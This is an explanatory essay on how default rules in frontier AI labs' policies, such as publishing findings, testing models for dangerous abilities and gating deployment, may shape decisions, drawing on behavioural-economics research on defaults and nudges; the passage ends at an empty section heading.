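# How default settings in AI lab policies shape researchers' decisions

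## What a default is and where AI developers set them

A default is the outcome that follows if the person or team takes no action. For example, a phone uses the ringtone its maker chose until the owner changes it. Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set defaults mostly in written policies. Unless someone steps in, these defaults determine whether a research finding is made public, whether anyone tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and whether the model may be put into use. It is unclear how much they change what researchers and their managers do, and no published experiment appears to have varied a default inside an AI lab. Most of the evidence comes from offices, journals and universities, and it applies to AI labs only to the extent that they resemble those places.

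### An example from the office printer

Egebark and Ekström (2013), in *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, switched the default on 25 printers at a large Swedish university from single-sided to double-sided printing, on dates drawn at random. Anyone could still choose single-sided printing with a mouse click. Daily paper use fell by 15 percent, starting on the day of the switch, and was still at the lower level more than six months later. The two economists estimate that the default determined whether about a third of all printing was single-sided or double-sided. An earlier e-mail from the university's environmental coordinator, which asked staff in some of the departments to print double-sided and reminded them how simple it was, had no effect.

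The switch changed double-sided printing from opt-in, where it happened only if someone asked for it, to opt-out, where it happened unless someone declined it. The university could instead have required an active choice, with no preset option, by having the printers prompt users to pick one side or two every time and print nothing until they answered. Removing single-sided printing altogether would have been a mandate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work is the subject of MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Tee Up Choices*, also separates defaults from mandates and bans, because a default steers people but still lets them opt out.

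Even active choice, which requires people to state a preference, needs a default. As Sunstein (2014) points out in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, somebody still has to decide what happens to people who refuse to choose. One of his examples is an employer that makes new staff state whether they want health insurance as a condition for starting work. The default for someone who never answers is not starting the job.

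Status quo bias is a preference for the current or preset option that is stronger than its merits explain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it by giving students different versions of the same decision. In one version no option was already in place, and in the others one was. Students chose an option more often when it was the one in place. Keeping a default doesn't prove the bias, though, because a staff member who doesn't care how a document looks has no reason to change the printer's default settings.

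Samuelson and Zeckhauser also expected the effect to be stronger outside experiments, because organisations can pressure their members to leave things as they are, and people may not notice in daily work that they have a choice. They did not test either reason, but both apply to a research lab at least as well as to a student answering a questionnaire.

An organisation has defaults whether or not anyone chose them. When Egebark and Ekström asked the heads of 19 university departments to allow a switch to double-sided printing as the default, 18 agreed, which suggests that the printers had arrived set to single-sided and nobody had changed them. The switch saved a typical department about 60 dollars a year, too little for its head to spend time on. A lab with no rule on publication also has a default, because a finding that nobody writes up stays inside the lab.

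### Rules with exceptions, and the people who grant them

Many policies set a requirement and include a process for getting exceptions. The requirement works as a default because it applies unless someone gets an exception.

Harvard's open-access policy is a clear example of a default. In February 2008 the Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted to give the university a licence to make its members' scholarly articles freely available. An author can have the licence waived for any article, although people called the policy a mandate. Stuart Shieber, the computer scientist who proposed it, promised that nobody would have to argue for a waiver, and *more on harvard mandate* (Suber, 2008) quotes him as saying that "the dean will provide a waiver".

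The Berkman Klein Center's *Drafting a policy*, a guide for universities that want similar rules, explains the reasoning behind this design. The centre advises them to grant every waiver without question, but only for one article at a time. A standing waiver for all of an author's future work would defeat the purpose of "shifting the default". The centre advises against an opt-in policy, which it considers "equivalent to no policy at all", since academics are already free to share their articles.

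A Harvard author who wants an exception has to go through a dean, but the dean will not refuse. An approver in an AI lab often can refuse, which is the main difference between an organisation's default and a consumer's. A printer user can opt out in a few seconds, while a researcher may have to write a case, wait for an answer, and use up some goodwill with a person who will review their work again. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because the number of exceptions depends on both how many researchers ask and how many requests are approved. If a lab grants very few, its researchers may be content with the rule, or they may have stopped asking.

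When an approver doesn't respond to a request, the default is either to treat it as approved or to keep the researcher waiting. This default can make a policy loose or strict.

### The three defaults in a lab

The first default is whether a lab publishes a finding unless someone decides to hold it back, or keeps it internal unless someone decides to release it.

The second area where AI developers set defaults is evaluation. A lab may test every model for dangerous abilities unless someone grants an exemption, or it may test a model only when someone requests it.

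The third default concerns deployment. A developer may deploy a model unless someone objects, or hold it until a stated condition is met or a named person approves. The second arrangement, called a deployment gate, can apply to public release and to internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems.

All three appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, though a model derived from one that fell short of the danger level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. OpenAI holds back a model past that level until safeguards are in place. The company publishes redacted results for major launches, while the internal summary is opt-in, available to employees who request it.

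Some of these defaults take effect without anyone acting, and others don't. A printer applies its default setting automatically, and a gate can work the same way if access to the model stays off until someone turns it on. But an evaluation happens only if someone runs it, even when the policy makes it the default. "Evaluated unless exempted" is therefore a default only on paper if a missing evaluation doesn't hold up anything else, such as the launch.

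Open-access policies ran into the same problem. The licence takes effect through the faculty vote itself, so it covers authors who forget about it. But the university also needs a copy of the article, which someone has to submit. The Berkman Klein Center recommends requiring authors to submit one even if they have waived the licence.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Labs' rules on testing and release mostly sit in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models and on the safeguards they require. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Other elements were less common:

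| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

By this count, a quarter of the companies had published a framework that set no conditions for stopping a deployment. Such a framework may still describe sensible safeguards.

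A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It then needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

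Tests do not always show whether a model is over a threshold, so a lab also needs a default for unclear evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, records that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Under the opposite default, where a model counts as below the threshold until someone proves otherwise, the same test results would not have triggered any action.

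A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report how the model was tested and what safeguards it has. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from its system cards.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises. In the first, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. By then, California lawmakers had built on the idea with SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company that ignores its own default may therefore also be breaking the law.

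### Who decides what

In most research organisations, a researcher decides which experiments to run and whether to start a write-up, and a manager decides how much time the work gets and when it is finished. AI labs also have safety reviewers, who judge test results and safeguards, and leaders above them, who decide on release.

At OpenAI, the reviewers form a Safety Advisory Group, which reads the test reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, since under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.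 They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report.

The same written default can constrain people differently. A researcher who wants an exception needs someone's permission, while the executives who decide on a launch help write the rule and are much closer to being able to make an exception themselves. Evidence that junior staff stick to defaults would therefore not show that chief executives do.

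### Four links from document to result

A lab can change a default and go on exactly as before. To find out whether it has, one can follow the change along a chain of four links:

1. The document changes. A policy, form or report has new content.
2. The activity changes. People run tests or write papers that they otherwise would not have.
3. The decision changes. Someone publishes, delays, restricts or releases differently.
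4. The result in the world changes. Fewer people misuse a model, say, or outsiders catch an error sooner.

Only a few steps linked the printers' default setting to total paper use, and Egebark and Ekström traced them all. They found that staff had not offset the saving by printing more once each document used less paper.

Success at one link in the chain is weak evidence of success at the next. Even changing a default sometimes fails to change what people choose. Columbia Business School researchers who pooled 58 studies of defaults found a large average effect, but some of the defaults had no effect. Outside checks may also cover only the early links. Anthropic commissions a review of its own policy roughly once a year, and that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It can establish that a report exists and that people took the required steps, but it doesn't go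 beyond the second link.

A hypothetical case shows how a default can change the first link and no other. Suppose a lab tests models meant for internal use only when somebody asks, and about three in ten get tested. In March, it starts requiring every model to be tested for dangerous abilities before colleagues may use it, unless the head of safety grants an exemption. The lab adds a line for test results to the access form, and to save time, the software fills in the latest results on file for that family of models.

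A team then trains an existing model further on chemistry papers and submits the form. The line shows two-month-old results for the original model, and the form is accepted even though nobody has tested the new version. Colleagues get the new version on the Monday the team had planned. By summer every form includes results and the lab reports 100 percent coverage, up from 30 percent, though its staff run no more tests than in February. This is paper compliance, where a lab produces the required document without changing the activity it concerns.

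Suppose instead that the team runs a fresh test, but the manager has already promised the model for Monday and doesn't open the results. The test has changed what the team does without changing the decision. Or suppose the manager reads worrying results, holds the model back for a week, and then gives the same people the same access. The decision has changed, but probably with no effect beyond the week's delay.

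The third link is the hardest to judge from outside, because a good test often shouldn't change the decision. If the chemistry model turns out to be harmless, the manager is right to release it on Monday. Outsiders need to know whether the manager would have held it back after a bad result, and they can't learn that from a single launch with clean results.

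## Why people keep a default: the theory and its predictions for researchers

Whether a new default changes what people do depends largely on why they kept the old one. Psychologists and economists usually give three reasons. Leaving a default takes effort, people read it as advice from whoever set it, and they come to treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching. These reasons call for different remedies. A shorter form, for instance, reduces the effort of switching, but people may still read the default as advice.

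### Effort, advice and loss

Changing a default takes thought as well as paperwork. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that someone who has already analysed a choice may sensibly stick with the answer rather than repeat the work, and that someone who has forgotten the analysis may assume it was sound. At a lab that keeps findings internal by default, a researcher considering publication has to work out whether it is a good idea and write a request. Keeping the default to avoid that effort can be rational.

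The idea that people treat defaults as advice comes mainly from *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006). They ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concluded that defaults work partly because they reveal what policymakers think. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began enrolling some of its staff in a pension plan automatically. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) recounts that employees whom the change did not cover also shifted their savings towards the default fund. This is hard to explain unless they treated the default as advice. They can't have been avoiding effort, because moving towards the fund took more work than doing nothing. The same employees did not shift towards the default contribution rate, probably because people know more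 about how much they need to save than about which fund to pick.

People also follow a default more closely when it changes something, such as enrolling them, than when it leaves things as they are. Tannenbaum's *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects* attributes this to what each kind of default signals. If that is right, a written rule that findings are published unless someone objects should carry more weight as advice than an old habit of not publishing.

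The third reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If people treat the default as their starting point, they see its advantages as things they would give up by switching. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) studied this thinking in *Partitioning Default Effects*. They asked adults to imagine that a contractor had fitted their renovated home with one type of light bulb and was offering to swap it for another, with no charge for labour. Some started with cheap, inefficient bulbs and the others with expensive, efficient ones. When participants listed their thoughts, they tended to give more reasons for keeping the installed bulbs, and to give them earlier. In a further experiment, switching the default moved choices by 39 percentage points when participants had to start with the case for the installed bulb, but by only 7 points, too few to distinguish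 from chance, when they had to start with the case for the other bulb.

In the same experiments, neither the time people took to decide nor their sense that the contractor wanted them to keep the default predicted whether they kept it. But a contractor has little authority over light bulbs, and switching took one word, so this was a weak test of both advice and effort. Dinner and colleagues expect effort to matter more when a choice is difficult, and advice to matter more when a choice is socially significant. Deciding whether to publish a hazardous research result is both.

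*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 58 studies, found that defaults had larger effects where people saw them as advice or as the existing state of affairs. This finding needs some caution because the analysts had to judge afterwards why the defaults worked, using studies that had not investigated the cause (Lemken, 2021, *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*).

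In an organisation, the status quo is often somebody's earlier decision, which gives that person a further reason to keep it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a classroom exercise in which students decided whether to launch a product, and more than 90 percent said yes. After learning that the first year had gone badly, about 60 percent still chose to continue. Other students got the same news but were told that a different group of managers had made the original decision, and only about 35 percent of them continued. A team that has already approved a launch date may therefore be a poor judge of whether to keep it.

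Regret is another reason people keep a default, since they tend to feel worse about harm that follows from something they did than from inaction. A researcher who gets permission to release a result and then sees it misused is easy to blame, but nobody is likely to trace the harm caused by not releasing a useful result.

### A model of switching costs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a default could affect which papers are published. Suppose a lab's researchers finish 100 papers. Publishing a paper is worth *v* to its author, and the values of *v* are spread evenly from −10 to +10. A negative *v* means the author would rather keep the paper private. Departing from the default carries a burden *c*, measured on the same scale, which includes time, delay and personal risk. The author departs only if the gain is larger than *c*.

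If *c* is 2, then under a closed default, where papers stay internal unless the author acts, authors publish only those with *v* above 2. That range covers 8 of the 20 points, or 40 of the 100 papers. Under an open default, where papers come out unless the author acts, authors withhold only those with *v* below −2. That is also 40 papers, so 60 come out. The 20 papers with *v* between −2 and 2 come out only under the open default.

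| Switching cost *c* | Published, closed default | Published, open default | Papers the default decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The default determines the outcome for a share of papers equal to *c* divided by the largest possible *v*, which here is 10. A lab can therefore weaken a default by shortening the request form or answering requests faster, without changing the policy.

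*v* measures only a paper's value to its author, so the papers in the middle, which their authors care least about, may still matter to other people. A failed replication may do nothing for a researcher's career and still save another lab months of work, and a default is likely to determine what happens to it.

If an approver grants only half the requests, then with *c* = 2 and a closed default, authors still ask to publish 40 papers, but only 20 come out. That is as many as when *c* was 6 and there was no approver, but they are different papers. A high *c* discourages authors from asking about their less valuable papers, while an approver who ignores *v* also blocks some of the most valuable ones.

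Authors may also learn how often requests are approved. If a request carries a burden of 2 and succeeds half the time, it is worth making only when *v* is above 4. Authors then request permission for 30 papers and publish 15. The approval rate is still 50 percent, so a lab that tracks only that rate won't notice that requests have fallen by a quarter.

### When making people choose works better

This model assumes that authors decide once, but real researchers can put a decision off. Carroll and colleagues built their theory of the best default around such delay. In their model, an employee starts at a default savings rate, and the switching cost changes each period because some weeks are busier than others. Until the employee switches, the wrong rate causes a loss in every period, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the right rate. Waiting can still make sense, because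 switching is easier in a quiet week.

People who give too much weight to the present can keep a default even when changing it would be worth the effort. Suppose a request to publish a paper takes 2 units of effort now and brings 3 units of benefit later, and a researcher counts anything later at half its value. Today the researcher weighs 2 units of effort against 1.5 units of benefit and puts the request off. Making the request next week looks worthwhile, because the effort and the benefit are then both in the future and count as 1 and 1.5. But when next week arrives, the effort counts as 2 again, so the researcher puts the request off again and the paper stays unpublished.

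The best arrangement in the model depends on how badly people procrastinate and how much their needs differ. If they procrastinate little and have similar needs, a default in the middle of the range works well. If their needs vary more, a default towards one end can be better, because it gives the people it suits worst a strong reason to switch quickly. Requiring an active choice works best when people procrastinate badly and their needs differ widely.

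Carroll and colleagues studied active choice at a large financial company that required new employees to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The company later replaced the form with a phone line that employees could call at any time. Early enrolment was 28 percentage points higher under the form. There was no penalty for ignoring the form, but only about 5 percent of new employees did, probably because it came with legally required forms and the personnel department chased up missing ones. Just getting people to think about retirement saving seems to do much less. At another company, 3.3 percent of non-members who answered a survey about their retirement saving joined the plan in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who never answered.

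A lab could copy the form by requiring each team to mark its project "publish" or "hold" within 30 days of finishing it, perhaps on the form the team uses to request computing time for its next project. If either choice took the same effort, authors in the model would publish 50 papers, halfway between the numbers published under the two defaults. In practice, the result may be closer to the number under the closed default. The few studies in Lemken's review that tested all three arrangements suggest that moving from an unwanted default to active choice changes less than moving from active choice to the preferred default.

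Active choice is also a poor fit for some decisions. Carroll and colleagues recommend defaults where people lack expertise, and a researcher who knows whether a paper is finished may know little about how somebody could misuse it. They also measure success in their model by the welfare of the person choosing. A deployment gate is meant to protect other people, so a team's dislike of it isn't a reason to remove it.

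Even for decisions that mostly affect the researcher, the right policy depends on why people keep the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that if people keep a default out of a real preference, the planner should pick the one that the fewest people will leave, but if they keep it by mistake, the planner should get them to choose for themselves. If findings stay unpublished because a write-up takes a month that the researcher could use better, a compulsory form only adds paperwork. If they stay unpublished because nobody got round to it, the form may help a lot. A lab can't tell which situation it is in by counting unpublished findings.

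### Slippery defaults

So far the difficulty of switching has been treated as fixed, but someone who wants people to leave a default can make switching easier. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) calls defaults that fail in this way "slippery". Its main example is a US regulation that, by default, barred banks from charging overdraft fees on most card payments unless the customer signed up. Banks made money from the fees and controlled the sign-up process. Willis found that they could systematically undermine what usually makes a default stick, and that the customers who left the default may have been those who would have gained most from staying. The article concludes that a protective default probably won't work against firms with the motive and the means to move people off it, unless substantive regulation backs it up.

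In the switching-cost model, suppose *c* is 6 and a colleague who wants the publicity offers to write every publication request. If that lowers *c* to 0.5, the number of papers published under the closed default rises from 20 to 47 or 48, with no change to the policy. The same could happen at a deployment gate if the product team drafts the exemption and the manager only has to sign it. Pressure for exemptions is probably strongest for the most capable models, because they are worth the most money, and they may also need the gate most.

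Making a decision harder to understand doesn't reliably protect the default. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) distinguish the effort of completing the opt-out procedure from the effort of getting informed. The first makes people more likely to keep the default, while the second can make them less likely to keep it, because they opt out without knowing what they are giving up. A manager with a 90-page test report and a one-line exemption form may well sign the form without reading the report.

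### Rules that never reach the work

A default can also fail even if nobody opts out. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal rules because the outside world expects them, then keep those rules separate from daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. Decoupling can last for years because outsiders get the policy they asked for while staff keep the routines that get the work done. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), a summary of the overdraft article on the blog Credit Slips, Willis similarly argues that consumer defaults may do little more than help firms "defuse political demands" for real protection.

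Slippery and decoupled defaults should produce different exemption records. When people are leaving a slippery default, a lab that keeps proper records will log a growing number of exemptions. A decoupled default produces hardly any, because nobody needs permission to depart from a rule that doesn't affect their work. An auditor who treats a low exemption count as a good sign could therefore give the highest rating to the lab whose default has the least effect.

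Decoupling is most likely where following the rule would take a team a lot of time and outsiders check only the document. It can happen unintentionally, as when a policy team writes a rule in good faith and never finds out that the engineers' software has no step for it.

### Whether experts with firm views ignore defaults

One objection is that much of this evidence concerns light bulbs and pensions, which many people find dull or confusing, whereas AI researchers understand their work and their careers depend on it. In the model, a researcher with stronger feelings has a wider range of *v*. If *v* runs from −40 to +40 and *c* is still 2, the default decides only 5 papers in 100.

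But these researchers are also short of time, which raises *c*. If *c* rises to 8, the default again determines the outcome for 20 papers. Stronger preferences weaken a default only if they grow faster than *c*, the burden of acting on them.

The experimental evidence for the objection is weaker than it first appears. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that the bias weakens as preferences get stronger. In the equations they fitted to their students' answers, an option that 20 percent choose when there is no existing option rises to 34 percent when it is the existing one, while an option that 80 percent choose rises only to 83 percent. But the popular option falls to 66 percent when its rival is the existing one. Changing which option is the existing one therefore moves about 17 percent of students in both cases, and the form of the equations guarantees this. The equations also reflect how many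 students liked an option, not how strongly any of them felt about it.

The pension data support the objection better. Carroll and colleagues found that among employees who had to sign up themselves, those who chose higher contribution rates, and so had more to lose by staying out, tended to join sooner.

Education and high stakes don't seem enough to make people leave a default. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the retirement plan that many American academics use. Every year, members could change how they split new contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, but only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so, and only about a third thought their original split had been an informed choice. At Harvard, 31 percent of longer-serving employees had the long-established Blue Cross health plan, compared with 10 percent of those who joined in 1986. Some of the longer-serving employees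 may have had good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

Professors are not usually experts in pensions, though, and none of these studies covered experts making decisions in their own field. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's closest example comes from the history of science. For 90 years, astronomers saw Uranus but didn't recognise it as a planet, because they assumed there were no planets in that part of the sky. These experts clung to an established belief, but there was no rule they could have opted out of.

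The objection therefore probably holds for a researcher's most important work but not for much of the rest. A researcher whose reputation depends on a paper will keep asking to publish it under almost any default. The default should matter much more for side results, negative findings and optional tests. It should also matter more in the week before a launch, when time is short, than in a quiet month, even for the same person.

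Expertise should weaken the advice effect in particular, as it seems to have done with contribution rates. An experienced chemist is unlikely to take a form's preset answer as guidance on chemistry, but new staff might, and so might a machine-learning engineer answering a question about biological weapons.

Researchers who depart from a default may choose an option close to it. When Harvard added a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan, about 5 percent of all enrolled employees switched to it from the standard version in one year, while very few moved to unfamiliar plans. If a lab's default is not to publish, its researchers might similarly request a redacted summary or a delayed release more often than full publication.

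Under the model, a default is least likely to hold back the executives who decide on launches, because a launch is worth more to them than a paper is to its author.

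## Experiments on how far defaults move choices

In a default experiment, researchers offer several groups the same choice and change only what happens if participants do nothing. Across several dozen experiments, the default changes a large share of choices on average. That average poorly predicts the effect of any particular default, because some defaults have very large effects and a few backfire.

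### An organ donation experiment

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published one of the best-known default experiments in 2003. As White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) describe it in *The Limits of Defaults*, people online imagined moving to a new state and decided whether to be organ donors there. The opt-out group would be donors unless they declined, the opt-in group would be donors only if they signed up, and a third group had no default and had to choose. In the opt-out group, 82 percent agreed to donate, compared with 42 percent in the opt-in group and 79 percent in the third group.

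Most people in the active-choice group, who had to give an answer, agreed to donate. The opt-out default barely raised that share, while the opt-in default cut it by nearly half, which accounts for almost all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults. In the studies Lemken reviewed, by contrast, active choice gave results closer to those of the unwanted default. A lab that replaces "internal unless someone asks" with a compulsory question therefore can't be sure how much of an open default's effect it will get.

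The participants' answers did not commit them to anything. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that in real registers, the rate of donor registration is nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that count people as donors unless they object. But those countries differ in other ways too, and registration does not always lead to a transplant.

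### The average across 58 studies

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. By May 2017 they had 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. More than half of those people were in a single trial with a German energy supplier. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 puts the average person in the opt-out group above about three quarters of the opt-in group.

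In the 38 sets of results where people made a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. With an effect of that size, if 40 people in 100 would sign up under opt-in, about 67 would stay in under opt-out.

In 46 of the 58 studies, the default had a clear effect in the expected direction. Ten showed no clear effect, and in two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. Only about 2 percent of the variation in results came from chance in who took part, and the rest reflected real differences between the studies. White and colleagues cite a study in which fewer parents accepted the human papillomavirus vaccine for their sons when acceptance was the default. 75 percent accepted when they had to opt in, and only 52 percent when they had to opt out.

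Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental decisions, possibly because people have firmer views about the environment than about products, though Jachimowicz and colleagues did not measure how firm those views were. The effect was about 0.32 larger for each point, on a scale from 0 to 2, that a default came across as advice, and about 0.31 larger for each point that it came across as the existing state of affairs.

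The effort of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments varied it much. Real policies vary it a lot. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick box for declining organ donation with a notarised statement. Departing from a default in an AI lab can take real effort, so this finding probably doesn't carry over to labs.

Effects also did not differ detectably between field and laboratory studies, or between choices with and without real financial consequences. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to apply the findings at work, but 58 results are too few to test so many features reliably. Even together, these features left most of the variation in effects unexplained.

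### The dispute over publication bias

If studies that find an effect are more likely to get published, the average effect in published studies will be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found signs of the opposite. They estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing and that adding them would have raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because such checks work poorly when results vary this much.

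The main dispute is about nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and nutrition labels are others. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 (corrected from 0.45). For defaults alone, the average was 0.62. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, but Mertens and colleagues judged the bias moderate and kept their main conclusion.

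Two groups of critics reanalysed the same data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of how selective publication distorts results, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data best. This reduced the average effect to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

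Neither group published a corrected figure for defaults alone. The closest is Maier and colleagues' estimate for "structure" nudges, which include defaults and other changes to how options are arranged. That estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about equally consistent with an effect and with none. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information. Szaszi and colleagues exempted defaults from their pessimism about nudges, but they relied on the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which made no downward correction.

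*Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022), a post on the blog Data Colada, objected to averaging the effects of nudges at all. It pointed out that the largest effect on food choices in the data came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. Averaging this effect with that of vegetarian menus doesn't help to predict what either would do. The post also suggested that researchers may not test defaults because everyone already knows they work, in which case the literature would be missing large effects as well as small ones.

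Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that in hindsight they would have written "No Overall Evidence" in their title. Their result for nudges as a whole was undecided, which does not show that nudges fail. They still thought it should greatly lower people's confidence in nudges, because only about a fifth of the effects were larger than 0.3 after correction.

A more recent reanalysis challenges the corrections. About 91 percent of the effects in the data are positive. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the models used in 2022 assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. The data fit equally well if most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot. Without the assumption, the average was 0.37 for effects in the intended direction, with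 an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This shows that many nudges work, but the average would be too optimistic as a forecast for a new nudge because it excludes those that backfire.

Larger syntheses have not settled the matter. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and other ways of changing behaviour. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after, according to the abstract in RePEc's *nep-nud New Economics Papers* (2025). Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a similar exercise limited to nudges. It found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no reliable way to identify the settings where nudges work. Both averages cover so many techniques that they are weak evidence about defaults.

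Repeating one default experiment with different groups is more informative. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a default experiment that researchers ran on 11 pools of participants, with a significant effect in 10 of them. The effects ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. The study reported every pool, so selective publication can't have hidden failures among them. The review also describes a default that backfired. People who received a letter with a prearranged colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to book their own.

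Defaults therefore probably change choices in most settings, though by less on average than 0.68 suggests. How much less is unknown. Among nudge studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results, the average effect was 0.23, about half the figure from Mertens and colleagues.

### Trials run by government units

Another way to deal with publication bias is to count every trial an organisation ran. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) did this for two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test behavioural ideas in public programmes. The data covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. The units' nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

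Some of the academic figure came from bad data. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, traced the three largest effects to one study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket, which compared sales with the previous week's instead of with those of a randomly chosen control group. Without this study, the academic average drops to 6.4 points, still more than four times the units' result. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the original gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

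Few of the units' trials tested defaults, so 1.4 points is not an estimate of what a default does at scale. A lab that copied a default from a journal article should still expect a smaller effect than the article reports, because the units could draw on published research when designing their trials and still found much smaller effects than those in the journals.

### Decisions made in two seconds

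White and colleagues thought differences in decision time might explain why default effects vary so much. In their experiments, people who had earned a 10-cent bonus decided whether to give it to a charity. Under the opt-out default, the money went to the charity unless they declined, and under the opt-in default, they kept it unless they agreed to give. In the main experiments, some people had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked.

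| Share who donated | Two seconds, opt-out | Two seconds, opt-in | No limit, opt-out | No limit, opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (119 people) | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| Third experiment (222 people) | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| All their studies combined (2,359 people) | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

In the combined data, the default moved donations by 45 percentage points when people had two seconds to decide and by 10 when they had no time limit. The effect without a limit was not statistically significant in any single experiment. In the fourth, a preregistered study with 637 participants, donation rates without a limit were 66 percent under opt-out and 64 percent under opt-in.

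The fourth experiment also separated the effect of having little time from the effect of knowing about it. The default moved choices by 65 points among people who didn't know they had only two seconds, and by 46 points among those who did. White and colleagues suggest that people who noticed the pressure tried to correct for it.

Part of the effect of the two-second limit may come from people who wanted to switch but ran out of time. In the third experiment, people with the limit took two seconds on average, so many of them used all the time they had. White and colleagues doubt this explanation, because participants with the limit did not report feeling less able to decide. The reason may not matter much for a lab, since a default also takes effect there when the team runs out of time to do anything else.

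The stakes were tiny, and people with no time limit took only about six seconds. Other experiments covered somewhat longer times and did not find that time mattered. In the light-bulb study by Dinner and colleagues, quick deciders took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute, and the default influenced both groups equally. White and colleagues also cite an experiment on hotel amenities in which people took four and a half to five minutes, and being told to take their time made no difference. They think both studies lacked a condition fast enough to reveal the effect. They may be right, but the light-bulb study shows that a default can have a large effect on people who have thought for about a minute.

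*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and that nudges work about as well on people who are deliberating as on people who are choosing automatically.

### Launches decided in days, papers decided over months

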